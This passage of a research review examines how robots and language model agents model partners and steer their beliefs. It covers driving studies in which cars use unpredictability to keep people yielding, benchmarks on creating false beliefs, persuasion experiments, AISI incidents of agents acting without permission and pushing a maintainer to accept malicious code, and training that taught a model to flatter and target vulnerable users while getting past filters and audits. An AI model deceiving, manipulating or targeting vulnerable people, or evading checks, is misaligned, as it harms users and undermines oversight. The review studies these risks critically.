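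*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot arm with five graduate students. The person and the robot built a structure from coloured pieces, and each had a private picture of how it should look from their own side. For each picture the person might have, a language model predicted the person's action, compared it with what they had done, and updated the robot's belief about which picture they had. A second version had the same planner and could also talk with the person, but did not estimate their picture. A third used a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

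The teams took 5.2 steps on average with goal inference, 6.4 without it, and 10.2 with reinforcement learning. Four of the five students gave up on the reinforcement learning robot in frustration after eight to fourteen steps, so the 10.2 isn't a completion time. Average trust scores afterwards were 84.9 with goal inference, 81.1 without it, and 57.1 with reinforcement learning.

With only five people, a difference of 1.2 steps is weak evidence that inferring the goal helped. The students may also have done much of the work themselves. They all completed the task with both language-model robots, but two of the language-model planners working together in simulation finished only six of ten structures. Two reinforcement learning policies working together finished all ten, in five steps on average, so the reinforcement learning policy's trouble was with unfamiliar partners.

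A team's score can clearly improve even when the person does worse. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people and agents intercepted targets together. When targets were scarce, teams scored best with an agent that ignored human intentions, but the people did worst with it. The agent did well enough on its own to more than make up for what its partner lost.

### What steering adds

To isolate the effect of steering, researchers would need to pair people with two agents that infer the same things about them, with only one agent trying to change what people do. Nakahashi and Yamada's maze game came close to this test. People did better with the agents that guided them than with the one that only helped. Hong and colleagues' test with a scripted cook also showed that their agent's advantage depended on its partner changing. The table-clearing robot earned more by planning around people's trust,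 although trust may not explain the gain.

Steering can help the team most when the partner would otherwise pursue a worse plan, as in the maze. If the partner already has a good plan, the agent gains nothing by changing it and can still interfere with the partner.

Some of the benefit may also come from letting the person influence the agent. Jiang, Croft and Burke (2024), in *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, added a reward for how much the other party's past behaviour affects the robot's next action:

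$$\mathrm{TE}_{H \to R} = \mathcal{H}(a_R \mid h_R) - \mathcal{H}(a_R \mid h_R, h_H)$$

Here $h_R$ and $h_H$ are the recent histories of the robot and the human, and $\mathcal{H}$ is again entropy. Suppose a person in a corridor is equally likely to step left or right. A robot that always steps out of their way scores one bit, because its move is unpredictable from its own history but certain once the person's history is known. A robot that always keeps right scores zero.

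In tests with people and physical robots in a corridor, this reward improved people's performance when the two had to cooperate. In the virtual version, robots trained to resist the person's influence mainly made cooperation worse. Jiang and colleagues argue that a responsive robot is easier to read, which helps the person respond to it. If so, the robot still changes the person's behaviour, but by making its own behaviour depend on theirs. An experiment that compares a steering agent only with an unresponsive one can't show whether the improvement comes from steering or from responsiveness.

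### How people learned to get past the car

Sagheb and colleagues tested whether steering lasts by having people meet the same kind of robot car 36 times: 12 on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. The car used the nested planning described earlier, with a reward for slowing the person down and a penalty for collisions. The person earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions.

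The 45 online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or try to pass. Another 10 people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They first practised without the robot car until they consistently reached expert scores, so that later improvement was less likely to come from better driving in general.

At first, the car often got people to yield. On the last drive, online participants passed it significantly more often than on the first, and simulator participants got significantly further along the road. Online participants had learned to ignore the car's manoeuvres, while simulator participants anticipated and avoided them. The only exception was the roundabout in the online study, where people had rarely yielded from the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way.

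This is strong evidence that the car's influence faded, but the study had no comparison group driving with a car that didn't try to influence them. Some of the change could have come from getting used to any robot car. People also had a reason to resist, because yielding lost them points. The study therefore doesn't show that people would stop following a teammate whose guidance helped them.

### Why a fixed model of the driver fails

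The nested planner predicts that if merging made the driver brake on the first day, it will still do so on the hundredth. Latent-strategy methods, such as Xie and colleagues', model the driver's strategy as changing, but only according to a fixed rule.

Sagheb and colleagues add a second hidden variable for the rule itself:

$$a_H^t = \pi_H(s^t, z^t)$$

$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t), \qquad \phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

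In the first line, the driver's action depends on the road $s$ and their current strategy $z$, such as driving defensively. The function $g_s$ describes how that strategy changes in response to the car, according to a rule $\phi$. A driver might start with the rule "slow down when the car cuts in" and later adopt "speed up when the car cuts in". The function $g_l$ describes how the car's behaviour changes the driver's rule.

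The car can observe the road and the driver's actions, but not $z$ or $\phi$, so it maintains a probability distribution over both. A driver who speeds up after a merge may be in an aggressive mood, or may have learned that speeding up works. In the first case, the car could wait and try again, but in the second, repeating the merge would be a mistake.

One of their simulations shows how this changes the best plan. The simulated driver becomes aggressive if the car has merged in front of them in more than three of the last six drives, and becomes cautious again only after a crash. In a simplified version where aggressive drivers never yield, a car that merges every time succeeds in the first four drives and then fails until there is a crash. A car that merges every other time never exceeds three in six, so it can succeed in 50 of 100 drives. To keep the driver yielding, the car has to skip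 some merges that would have worked.

In the full simulation of 100 drives, the car using the new framework slowed the driver more, had fewer collisions and earned more reward than the car using the nested planner. The nested planner is a special case of the framework in which the driver can see the car's whole plan and has no changing rule. The latent-strategy methods are another special case, in which $\phi$ stays constant.

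The framework takes a lot of computation because the planner has to consider how each action would affect both the driver and its own uncertainty about the driver. Each additional person adds more hidden variables. Sagheb and colleagues tested it only with one robot and one person at a time, and did not determine which approximations would work for groups.

### Keeping influence by being hard to predict

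In the first follow-up study, 11 people walked back and forth across a room to collect blocks for a tower while a drone flew across their path. Whenever they were about to meet, one had to let the other go first. Each person made 25 crossings with a drone that used the nested planner and 25 with one that used an approximation of the new framework. The second drone maximised

$$\lambda\, \mathcal{H}(\phi^{t+1}) + \sum_{t} r_R$$

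where $r_R$ rewards it for crossing quickly without a collision, and $\phi$ now stands for the person's belief about what the drone is trying to do. The entropy term gives the drone extra reward for keeping the person uncertain. In practice, it switched at random between backing off early and holding its course until the person was very close.

This drone spent significantly less time in reverse, which Sagheb and colleagues take as a sign that people yielded to it more. But reversing time also depends on how close the drone lets people come before it backs off, so it is an imperfect measure of what people did. People seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the more predictable drone, although the increase in its reversing time wasn't statistically significant.

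The second study gives better evidence. Twenty people drove on the highway and through the intersection, 30 times on each road with each of three cars. One car used the nested planner, another used the same planner with random noise added to its actions, and the third used the new framework. All three influenced people at first, but over the whole study people made significantly less progress with the third car than with either of the others. The third car also had fewer collisions at the intersection.

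People found the third car harder to predict and felt they had changed their own driving more because of it. Adding slight random noise to the car's movements didn't have the same effect. But the reduction in collisions is the only measured sign that people benefited from the lasting influence, and the car still earned its reward by slowing them down.

Mun and colleagues measured how this kind of influence affects trust. Thirty people drove 20 merging encounters with each of three versions of the researchers' car. The first version was designed to make drivers confident that it would give way. The second was designed to keep them unsure, with some extra weight on seeming assertive. The third switched to the second version's behavior when fewer than 60% of its recent merges had succeeded or when it estimated that the driver expected it to give way.

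Drivers increasingly took advantage of the car that gave way. They made less progress with the unpredictable car, but on a seven-point scale their median trust rating fell from 5 for the car that gave way to 2 for the unpredictable one, and comfort fell by the same amount. The switching car held drivers back about as well as the unpredictable car but had higher median ratings, at 3 for trust and 4 for comfort.

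A car could instead be assertive in a way that drivers can predict. In simulation, Mun and colleagues found that simulated drivers made as much progress against such a car as against the one that gave way. But they had programmed the simulated driver to become aggressive whenever it could predict the car for long enough, so the result mostly followed from that choice. A real driver who knows that a car will always take its turn might just let it go. Until someone tests this with people, it remains unclear whether lasting influence requires unpredictability or a consistent car would work as well.

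### What the fading means for the four views

Sadigh and colleagues are right that a car affects drivers whether or not it plans to, but the driving studies show that a plan based on how people currently react can stop working within a dozen encounters. The natural fix is to model how people adapt, but this also changes what the agent is designed to do. The drivers who learned to pass the car were protecting their own score from a car that was trying to lower it. A planner that anticipates this learning will search for actions that prevent or get around it.

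Defenders can reply that resistance isn't always justified, since the driver may be speeding or bullying a cautious car that is entitled to merge. An agent that understands how people adapt can also use that knowledge to hold back, for example by merging less often so that drivers don't become aggressive. Both points are fair, but they depend on the agent having the right objective. If the objective is wrong, people's ability to learn and push back is a useful safeguard, and the long-term planner weakens it.

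Fading is less of a problem for Nikolaidis and colleagues because their robot already gives way to people who keep refusing. Designers could extend the method to predict how adaptability changes, and have the robot give way on small matters so that people would follow it on larger ones. This may not help much, since few of the people who had refused to adapt in the repeated table task switched after the robot gave way. The robot would also be using its compliance to steer people.

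An agent that exchanges information with its partner may keep its influence longer. A person who learns that an agent's advice is reliable has reason to keep using it, whereas a driver who works out why a car is merging has reason to stop yielding. No study has tested this prediction by comparing honest advice with wordless steering over dozens of encounters. The view that agents should exchange information conflicts directly with the drone's entropy term, which rewards illegible motion.

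Supporters of removing the incentive to steer can point out that the objective adds up reward over all future encounters, so changing how a person adapts becomes a means to more reward. Carroll and colleagues describe the same danger in their result about longer planning horizons. When the benefit of steering fades after a few encounters, removing the incentive also loses less than a short experiment would suggest.

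But influence doesn't always fade. Parekh and colleagues' robot was still influencing people at the end of the block-tower study, where they had no reason to resist. People may also not resist because they don't notice the influence, as with some of the teachers in Callaghan and colleagues' study. Since people resist only when they notice the influence and have a reason to object, covert steering could last longest.

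### What happens after the experiment

None of these studies followed people for months. In the longest driving experiment, each person completed 180 short drives in a simulator, which is different from meeting the same car on the way to work for a year. Over a year, people might tire of resisting and stop, or they might find new ways around a car that seemed unpredictable at first.

Research on robots in general has the same gap. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that most studies in public places look at single encounters or combine data from different people, and that few follow the same individuals. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) had blind people use a navigation robot in three sessions over three weeks, whereas most evaluations in the field last a few hours. The paper warns that early behaviour often differs from how people eventually use a system.

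The steering studies also provide little evidence about how people behave in other settings. In their hallway test, Nikolaidis and colleagues studied a second task, but with the same robot. Sagheb and colleagues worry that cars that repeatedly merge in front of people could make those people drive more aggressively. To find out, researchers would have to observe them in ordinary traffic, including how they treat drivers who weren't in the experiment.

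## How well language model agents read partners and change their beliefs

The cars, robot arms and kitchen agents described so far mostly relied on a model of the partner that researchers had built or trained for one task. General-purpose language models such as GPT and Claude have no separate component for modeling a partner, yet they increasingly work as agents alongside people and other programs. Chirra and colleagues' kitchen results show that a language model can write code that anticipates a partner, at least when the partner is another program.

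To steer a partner deliberately, an agent has to work out what the partner knows, use that in its plans, and find actions that will change what the partner believes or does. An agent may be good at one of these skills and poor at another, so recent studies test them separately.

### Creating a belief without saying anything

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (June 2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether models can make a character believe something without telling them anything. The agent gets a list of goals for where things should be and what characters should believe. It then moves characters and objects between rooms until every goal is met.

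In one example, Olivia has to believe that the laptop is in the break room, while she is in the cafeteria and the laptop is in the reception. Everyone and everything starts in the same room. One solution is to

1. move Olivia and the laptop to the break room,
2. send Olivia to the cafeteria, and
3. move the laptop to the reception.

Characters believe only what they have observed, and they keep believing it until they observe something else. Olivia last saw the laptop in the break room, so she still thinks it is there. If the agent moved the laptop before sending her away, she would see the move and the plan would fail.

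Some goals require second-order theory of mind. Suppose the goal is for Liam to think that Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, when she knows it is in reception. The agent can let both of them see the laptop in the break room, take Liam away, and then move Olivia and the laptop to reception.

Slater and colleagues wrote 120 lists of goals and set each in five places, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, to make 600 tasks. Six models attempted every task. Forty people attempted 15 tasks each, so each task had one human attempt. The people dragged pictures around a screen because people in a pilot study had done badly with the text version the models used. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

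| | Only true beliefs | At least one false belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 79.5 |
| People | 89.4 | 54.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4 | 47.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.9 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 33.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.1 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.6 | 0.0 |

Overall, GPT-5, a model from August 2025, completed 82% of the tasks and people completed 64%. Its lead came entirely from the tasks that involved false beliefs. On the others, people did slightly better, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

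The comparison with people is limited because the participants were online workers earning about £9 an hour, with one attempt at each task. People with more practice or a stronger reason to succeed might do better. People's success rate varied less than GPT-5's across the five settings, which differed only in details such as the rooms and objects involved. The standard deviation was about 1 percentage point for people and about 5 for GPT-5.

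The characters were also much easier to influence than real partners because they went wherever the agent sent them without question. If an assistant sent a real person to the cafeteria for no reason, the person might refuse, or come back to check on the laptop.

### Why false beliefs are harder to create

Slater and colleagues call the lower success with false beliefs a positive signal for alignment, since models may be better at honest tasks than deceptive ones. But most of the evidence suggests that the models failed because the task was difficult rather than because they were unwilling to mislead anyone, which makes the result less reassuring.

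People showed the same gap, but theirs was 35 points, compared with 8 for GPT-5. They probably had no scruples about misleading an on-screen character about a laptop. Creating a false belief also takes more planning. The agent can give Olivia a true belief just by putting her in a room with the laptop, but to give her a false one, it has to control what she sees and then change something while she is away.

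Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story in which the goals came true, then asked the models where things were and what each character believed. Although answering didn't involve deceiving anyone, the two Haiku models, the oldest in the study, answered every question correctly for only 7% and 10% of the stories with false beliefs. This suggests that they understood false beliefs too poorly to plan how to create them.

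The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are more ambiguous. They passed the question version of 81% to 84% of the false-belief tasks but completed only 34% to 48% by acting. Either reluctance or the difficulty of making every goal true at once could explain this gap. These models also failed 23% to 36% of the tasks with only true beliefs, where reluctance would not apply.

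A clearer test would keep the moves the same and change the reason for them. The agent might hide a cake from Olivia because she is about to have a surprise party, or hide a laptop from her because someone is stealing it. If a model fails because it avoids helping with wrongdoing, it should succeed less often in the second case, whereas if it fails because the planning is difficult, it should do about equally well in both. Slater and colleagues gave no reasons for any of their goals, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

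If difficulty is the main cause, the gap should shrink as models improve, so it offers little lasting protection. GPT-5's gap is already small. There are also signs that newer models can mislead other players when a game requires it. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (November 2026), Patel had AI models play Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team tries to hide its leader's identity from the other players. He describes the models carrying out inventive schemes together and improvising bluffs, but he also found limits in their long-term strategy.

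### Knowing what a partner believes and planning with it

An agent that can say what its partner believes may still plan badly with that knowledge. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with six models: Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-6.1 Sol, and versions of Qwen3.5 with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

The model reads everything that happened, while each person in the story knows only part of it. For person $a$ at time $t$, the correct answer has two steps:

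$$H_{a,t} = \text{Access}(a, e_{1:t}, R), \qquad b_{a,t} = \text{Update}(b_{a,0}, H_{a,t}, R)$$

Here $e_{1:t}$ is everything that has happened, and $R$ is the rules about who can see or hear what. $H_{a,t}$ is the evidence that reached this person, and $b_{a,t}$ is what they now believe, given their starting belief $b_{a,0}$.

The paper illustrates this with three people, A, B and C, who want to meet at the earliest time that suits everyone. At first, all three are free at 14:00, 15:00 and 16:00. B then learns of a conflict at 14:00 and tells only A. C learns of a conflict at 15:00 and also tells only A. Based on what each person knows, A should propose 16:00, B should propose 15:00 and C should propose 14:00. A model that answers 16:00 for all three has found a time that works, but it has assumed that B and C have information they never received.

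The scheduling test used a larger version with five people, five meetings and sixteen time slots. Moving an existing appointment carried a penalty, and some appointments couldn't move at all. For each person, the model had to find the workable timetable with the lowest penalty, based on what that person knew.

Claude Opus 5.5 correctly stated the beliefs of all 455 people in one set of stories, but it found the best timetable for only 309 of them, or 68%. In a separate comparison on 335 timetables, Yin and colleagues gave the models the correct beliefs. Claude found the best timetable 232 times without this help, 259 times when given the beliefs in text, and 283 times when given them in symbols. With the text version, it produced 302 workable timetables, but 43 of them were more expensive than necessary. Much of its trouble was therefore with scheduling rather than with identifying beliefs.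 Gemini got all 335 right with or without help.

A high score here is weak evidence that a model used anyone's beliefs. In 466 of 485 cases, the best timetable for the real situation was also among the best given what the person knew, so a model could ignore beliefs and still usually be right. In the other 19 cases, where ignoring beliefs led to a wrong answer, Gemini found the best timetable every time, and Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol each found it 10 times. These 19 cases came from only six scheduling problems.

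In the household test, two simulated people had often last seen an object in different places. The model could assign them jobs, send them messages and have them explore. The table shows how many of 40 tasks each model completed, first on its own and then with the correct beliefs supplied.

| Model | On its own | With correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22 | 30 |
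| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 37 | 39 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 40 |

Correct beliefs helped the largest Qwen model most. The two smaller models each used the supplied beliefs to correctly answer at least 216 of 218 questions about where a particular person would look for an object. But the 9-billion-parameter model kept exploring and gave nobody a job in 35 of the 40 tasks.

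Claude completed nearly every household task, but it was right about only 71% of the beliefs of the people it was directing. Its task completion alone would therefore overstate how well it tracked them. Claude was especially poor at recognising when someone had no idea where an object was, getting fewer than half of those cases right. When the researchers told it which reports of an object's location each person had seen or heard, its accuracy rose to 92%.

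Beliefs still mattered for giving useful instructions. For comparison, Yin and colleagues ran simple hand-written programs on 43 household tasks. A program that put people's beliefs first completed 42 of them, while one that put the true state of the house first completed 13. A person who hasn't seen an object move may be unable to follow an instruction that assumes they know where it is.

Yin and colleagues ran each task only once per model, so small differences in the table, such as Claude's drop from 38 to 37, could be due to chance.

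### Telling the right partner in time

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) studies teams of agents in a simulated house where each agent knows something the others need. Some agents can't enter some of the rooms. Each agent can send only a few messages, and in many tasks only to certain teammates.

$K_A(\phi)$ means "agent A knows fact $\phi$". If A has to know that B knows the fridge is open, the goal includes $K_A(K_B(\phi))$. The benchmark's 300 tasks nest knowledge up to three levels deep. A team completes a task by getting the physical objects into the right state. Afterwards, the researchers ask the agents what their teammates know and separately score how well they read them.

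The table gives average results for the four models with complete runs. Juneja and colleagues generated the hard tasks partly from examples that leading models, including GPT-5.4, had failed.

| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
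| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

None of the seven models in the study completed any hard task three times in a row. Juneja and colleagues conclude that current models can often say what their partners know but can't reliably act on it.

The hard tasks show this gap, but the way they were generated exaggerates it. The generator learned from tasks that models had failed to complete, so low completion rates are partly built in. It didn't select for difficult belief questions, and models did much better on these questions in the hard set than in the standard set. On the standard tasks, both Gemini models acted correctly more often than they answered the belief questions correctly. The percentages correspond to about 40 tasks in each set rather than the full 150.

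Juneja and colleagues read 40 of the failures and judged that 37 happened because the agents dealt poorly with differences in what each of them knew. In one, an agent knew which cabinet the team needed but said so only after its partners had put the object on the wrong one. In another, the only agent that knew the right table first messaged a teammate it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to one it could. The agents could complete the same tasks when everyone knew everything, so a lack of physical skill is unlikely to have been the main problem.

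These mistakes are a problem for the view that agents should influence partners by exchanging information. An assistant that mentions the glass in the cabinet after the person has searched the fridge is being honest, but the information comes too late to help. Three of the models that Yin and colleagues tested in October completed nearly all their household tasks, so models may have improved since May. But those tasks were different, and a single model directed both people, so it didn't rely on teammates to share what they knew.

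Testing models only with questions could also underestimate their abilities. In Slater and colleagues' study, GPT-5 failed the question version of 102 false-belief tasks but completed 74 of them by acting. A safety test that only asked about beliefs would have missed most of that ability.

### Changing people's minds in conversation

These tests used simulated characters, but there is also strong evidence that models can change what real people think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI.

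In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The AI shifted their ratings about 13 points more than an unrelated chat did. Ordinary online workers shifted them 4.7 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament 7.2, and elite competitive debaters 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours preparing, and earned more when they persuaded people.

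Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Their average rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. This suggests that its lead came from giving people more information rather than from understanding them better.

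The result is therefore good evidence of influence but little evidence of conditional influence, because an AI can persuade many people by sending them all long lists of facts, without working out what each one wants or believes. The slower AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world, but the experiment doesn't show whether it adapted to the person to do so. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade by providing information, so they weren't testing what it would do on its own.

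AI also changed people's behaviour. In the last experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (December 2026) reviews two years of AISI research, including its persuasion work, with dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants. It lists both inference and persuasion among the abilities this research has demonstrated. A system that combined the two could choose facts to suit the person it was talking to, and might make its point in fewer than 294 words.

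### Influence that nobody asked for

In most of these tests, the task gave the agent a reason to influence others. Slater and colleagues specified the beliefs that the characters should end up with, Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade people, and players on the evil team in Patel's game win by lying. The results show what agents can do when they have such a goal, but not that an assistant with an ordinary task would start steering its partner. Slater and colleagues say that their own study doesn't indicate when a model would choose to create a false belief.

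Some evidence suggests that models exert milder influence without instructions. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (August 2026) measured which options five leading models preferred, then had the models advise simulated users whose priorities only sometimes matched those preferences. All five gave donation advice that leaned toward their own preferences, although nobody had told them to act on those preferences.

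This shows that a model can bring its own preferences into advice, but it could favour the same charity with every user. To steer a user, as this report uses the term, the model would have to choose its advice for its effect on that particular user. The users were also simulated, so the study can't show that any person changed their mind. Slama and colleagues also found no sign that the models' preferences affected how well they did complex tasks as agents.

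AISI's *Incident Report* from August 2026 describes a more serious case from the institute's own security testing. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people and organisations on the open internet without permission. AISI also describes an incident that summer in which a model tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, as a way to solve a cybersecurity challenge.

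So agents sometimes try to influence people without being told to when it helps them complete a task. But the testers had given these agents internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. The maintainer was also an outsider who stood in the agent's way, rather than a partner who shared its task. The figure of 10 in 122 includes every kind of unauthorised action, so it can't be used to estimate how often an assistant would manipulate someone it works with.

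To measure whether agents steer people's beliefs unprompted, researchers could give an agent and a person a shared task without mentioning influence. In half the sessions, the agent would score more if the person held a particular false belief, and in the other half the belief would not affect the score. If people ended up with the false belief more often when it benefited the agent, that would be evidence of unprompted steering. The person would need to be free to ask questions and refuse, unlike Slater and colleagues' characters.

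How well a language model agent reads its partner and changes the partner's beliefs may depend on how developers train the agent as well as on how capable it is. Even Garcia Segura and colleagues' small ShapeLLM agent learned to exploit its partner because doing so earned it more reward.

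## Whether a model of the person protects people or picks out the vulnerable

An assistant that can estimate how easily someone is led could use the estimate to slow down and check that they really want what they ask for. It could also use the estimate to decide whom to press, as Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot does when it guides the people it judges adaptable. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that models should learn what each user wants, but concedes that a model that understands someone's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could tailor its persuasion to them.

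A made-up example shows how the same estimate can serve both purposes. Suppose 2% of users would approve of an answer that harms them. A cue, such as the user saying they have nobody else to ask, appears in conversations with 90% of these users and 1% of the others. When the cue appears, the probability $p$ that the user is vulnerable rises from 2% to 65%.

One assistant earns a point if the user approves of its answer and loses a point if they don't. By giving the harmful answer, it expects to gain

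$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

which is positive when $p$ is above 50%. Another assistant earns reward for the user's welfare. Suggesting that the user sleep on the decision is worth nine points if they are vulnerable and loses one point of their time if they aren't, so it expects to gain

$$9p - (1-p) = 10p - 1$$

which is positive when $p$ is above 10%. At 2%, neither assistant has a reason to treat the user differently. At 65%, the one that wants approval gives the harmful answer and the other suggests waiting.

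### Training a model on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns when it is rewarded for users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked with simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. Training then made replies like those in the top-rated sixteenth of conversations more likely and replies like those in the bottom sixteenth less likely.

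In the first experiments, every simulated user gave feedback that a model could exploit. The table describes the four settings.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Booking a trip or event | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, or cast doubt on the plan |
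| Advice on trying something risky | Trying it and enjoying it at first | Play down the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. But it seems unlikely that everyone who talks to a chatbot about an addiction wants the addiction encouraged, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mixed population. Most users approved of good advice. The rest approved of harmful encouragement, and the model received notes implying that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

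Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving other users appropriate advice.

The researchers also gave a model trained with 10% exploitable users two versions of the same conversation, with different notes about the user. In both, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether a small amount would get him through the week. When the notes described him as relying heavily on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to take it. When they described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, it praised him for staying clean and challenged the idea that he needed the drug.

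The researchers had asked this model to write out its reasoning before answering. For the dependent version of the man, it wrote that it should validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". This written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, so the difference between the two replies is better evidence of targeting than the stated motive.

The model didn't need the word "gullible" to find these users. In follow-up experiments, half the users were exploitable and the researchers changed what gave them away:

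- With no notes and only subtle hints in the user's messages, the model struggled to tell users apart after one message but had no trouble after two.
- When all users began with identical messages, it had to find out through conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75% of the exploitable users and 20% of the others.
- When the only difference was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described their character.

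The colour result means that a model can target people without representing them as vulnerable. It only has to learn which details predict approval.

### Fixes that failed and tests that missed it

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. This made little difference in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up as much as three quarters of the data.

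They also had a second model, GPT-4o mini, remove harmful conversations before the first model could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had trouble recognising this as deception, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the error.

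Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language often showed no change after training. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety examples improved some scores without fixing the behaviour, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought it had worked.

The simulated users are the main limitation. The booking tool consistently failed, and users who took bad advice had a good time, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The experiments don't show how often targeting would arise in a real product. But targeting arose when only a small minority of users rewarded harmful answers, which is more plausible than most users rewarding them. Training also made Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters more harmful, although these are small and old compared with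 current models.

### Why random checks miss targeting

The 2% example from earlier shows how targeting can get past an audit. Suppose the assistant gives a harmful answer whenever the cue appears. The share of conversations with a harmful answer is then

$$0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.01 = 0.0278$$

or about 2.8%. An auditor who reads 30 conversations at random has a $0.9722^{30}$ chance of seeing none of them, which is 43%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor would have to read 107. These numbers are only illustrative, and they assume that the auditor recognises every harmful answer. If the auditor recognises three in four, the chance of missing the problem in 30 conversations rises to 53%.

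An auditor who poses as a vulnerable user does much better. Such a user gets a harmful answer 90% of the time, so two conversations expose the behaviour with 99% probability. But the auditor has to include the right cue. Pretending to be lonely and gullible would not expose a model that targets people who like red.

Williams and colleagues point out that only a model's developer can check its training conversations for unexpected cues. Outsiders usually can't see those conversations.

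### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began a full rollback on 28 April because the update made the model too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

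The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company's tests before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway.

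The episode supports two of Williams and colleagues' warnings in a real product, that rewarding approval can make a model worse for its users and that ordinary tests can miss the change. It isn't evidence of targeting, because OpenAI didn't report that the model treated vulnerable users differently. The company had seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it in general. Users noticed the problem quickly, perhaps because many saw it. If the model had flattered only 2% of them, fewer people would have complained.

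### What real users approve of

Williams and colleagues had to assume that some people reward answers that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this among users of Claude, a model made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to hand over important personal decisions. In one pattern, Claude confirmed users' claims that a conspiracy was watching them. In another, it wrote complete messages for users to send to romantic partners, and some who sent them later regretted it.

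Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained on these ratings would therefore reward some of the most worrying conversations.

The researchers also had a language model classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) carried a risk of severely distorting the user's beliefs. The more vulnerable the user appeared, the more likely the conversation was to carry one of these risks.

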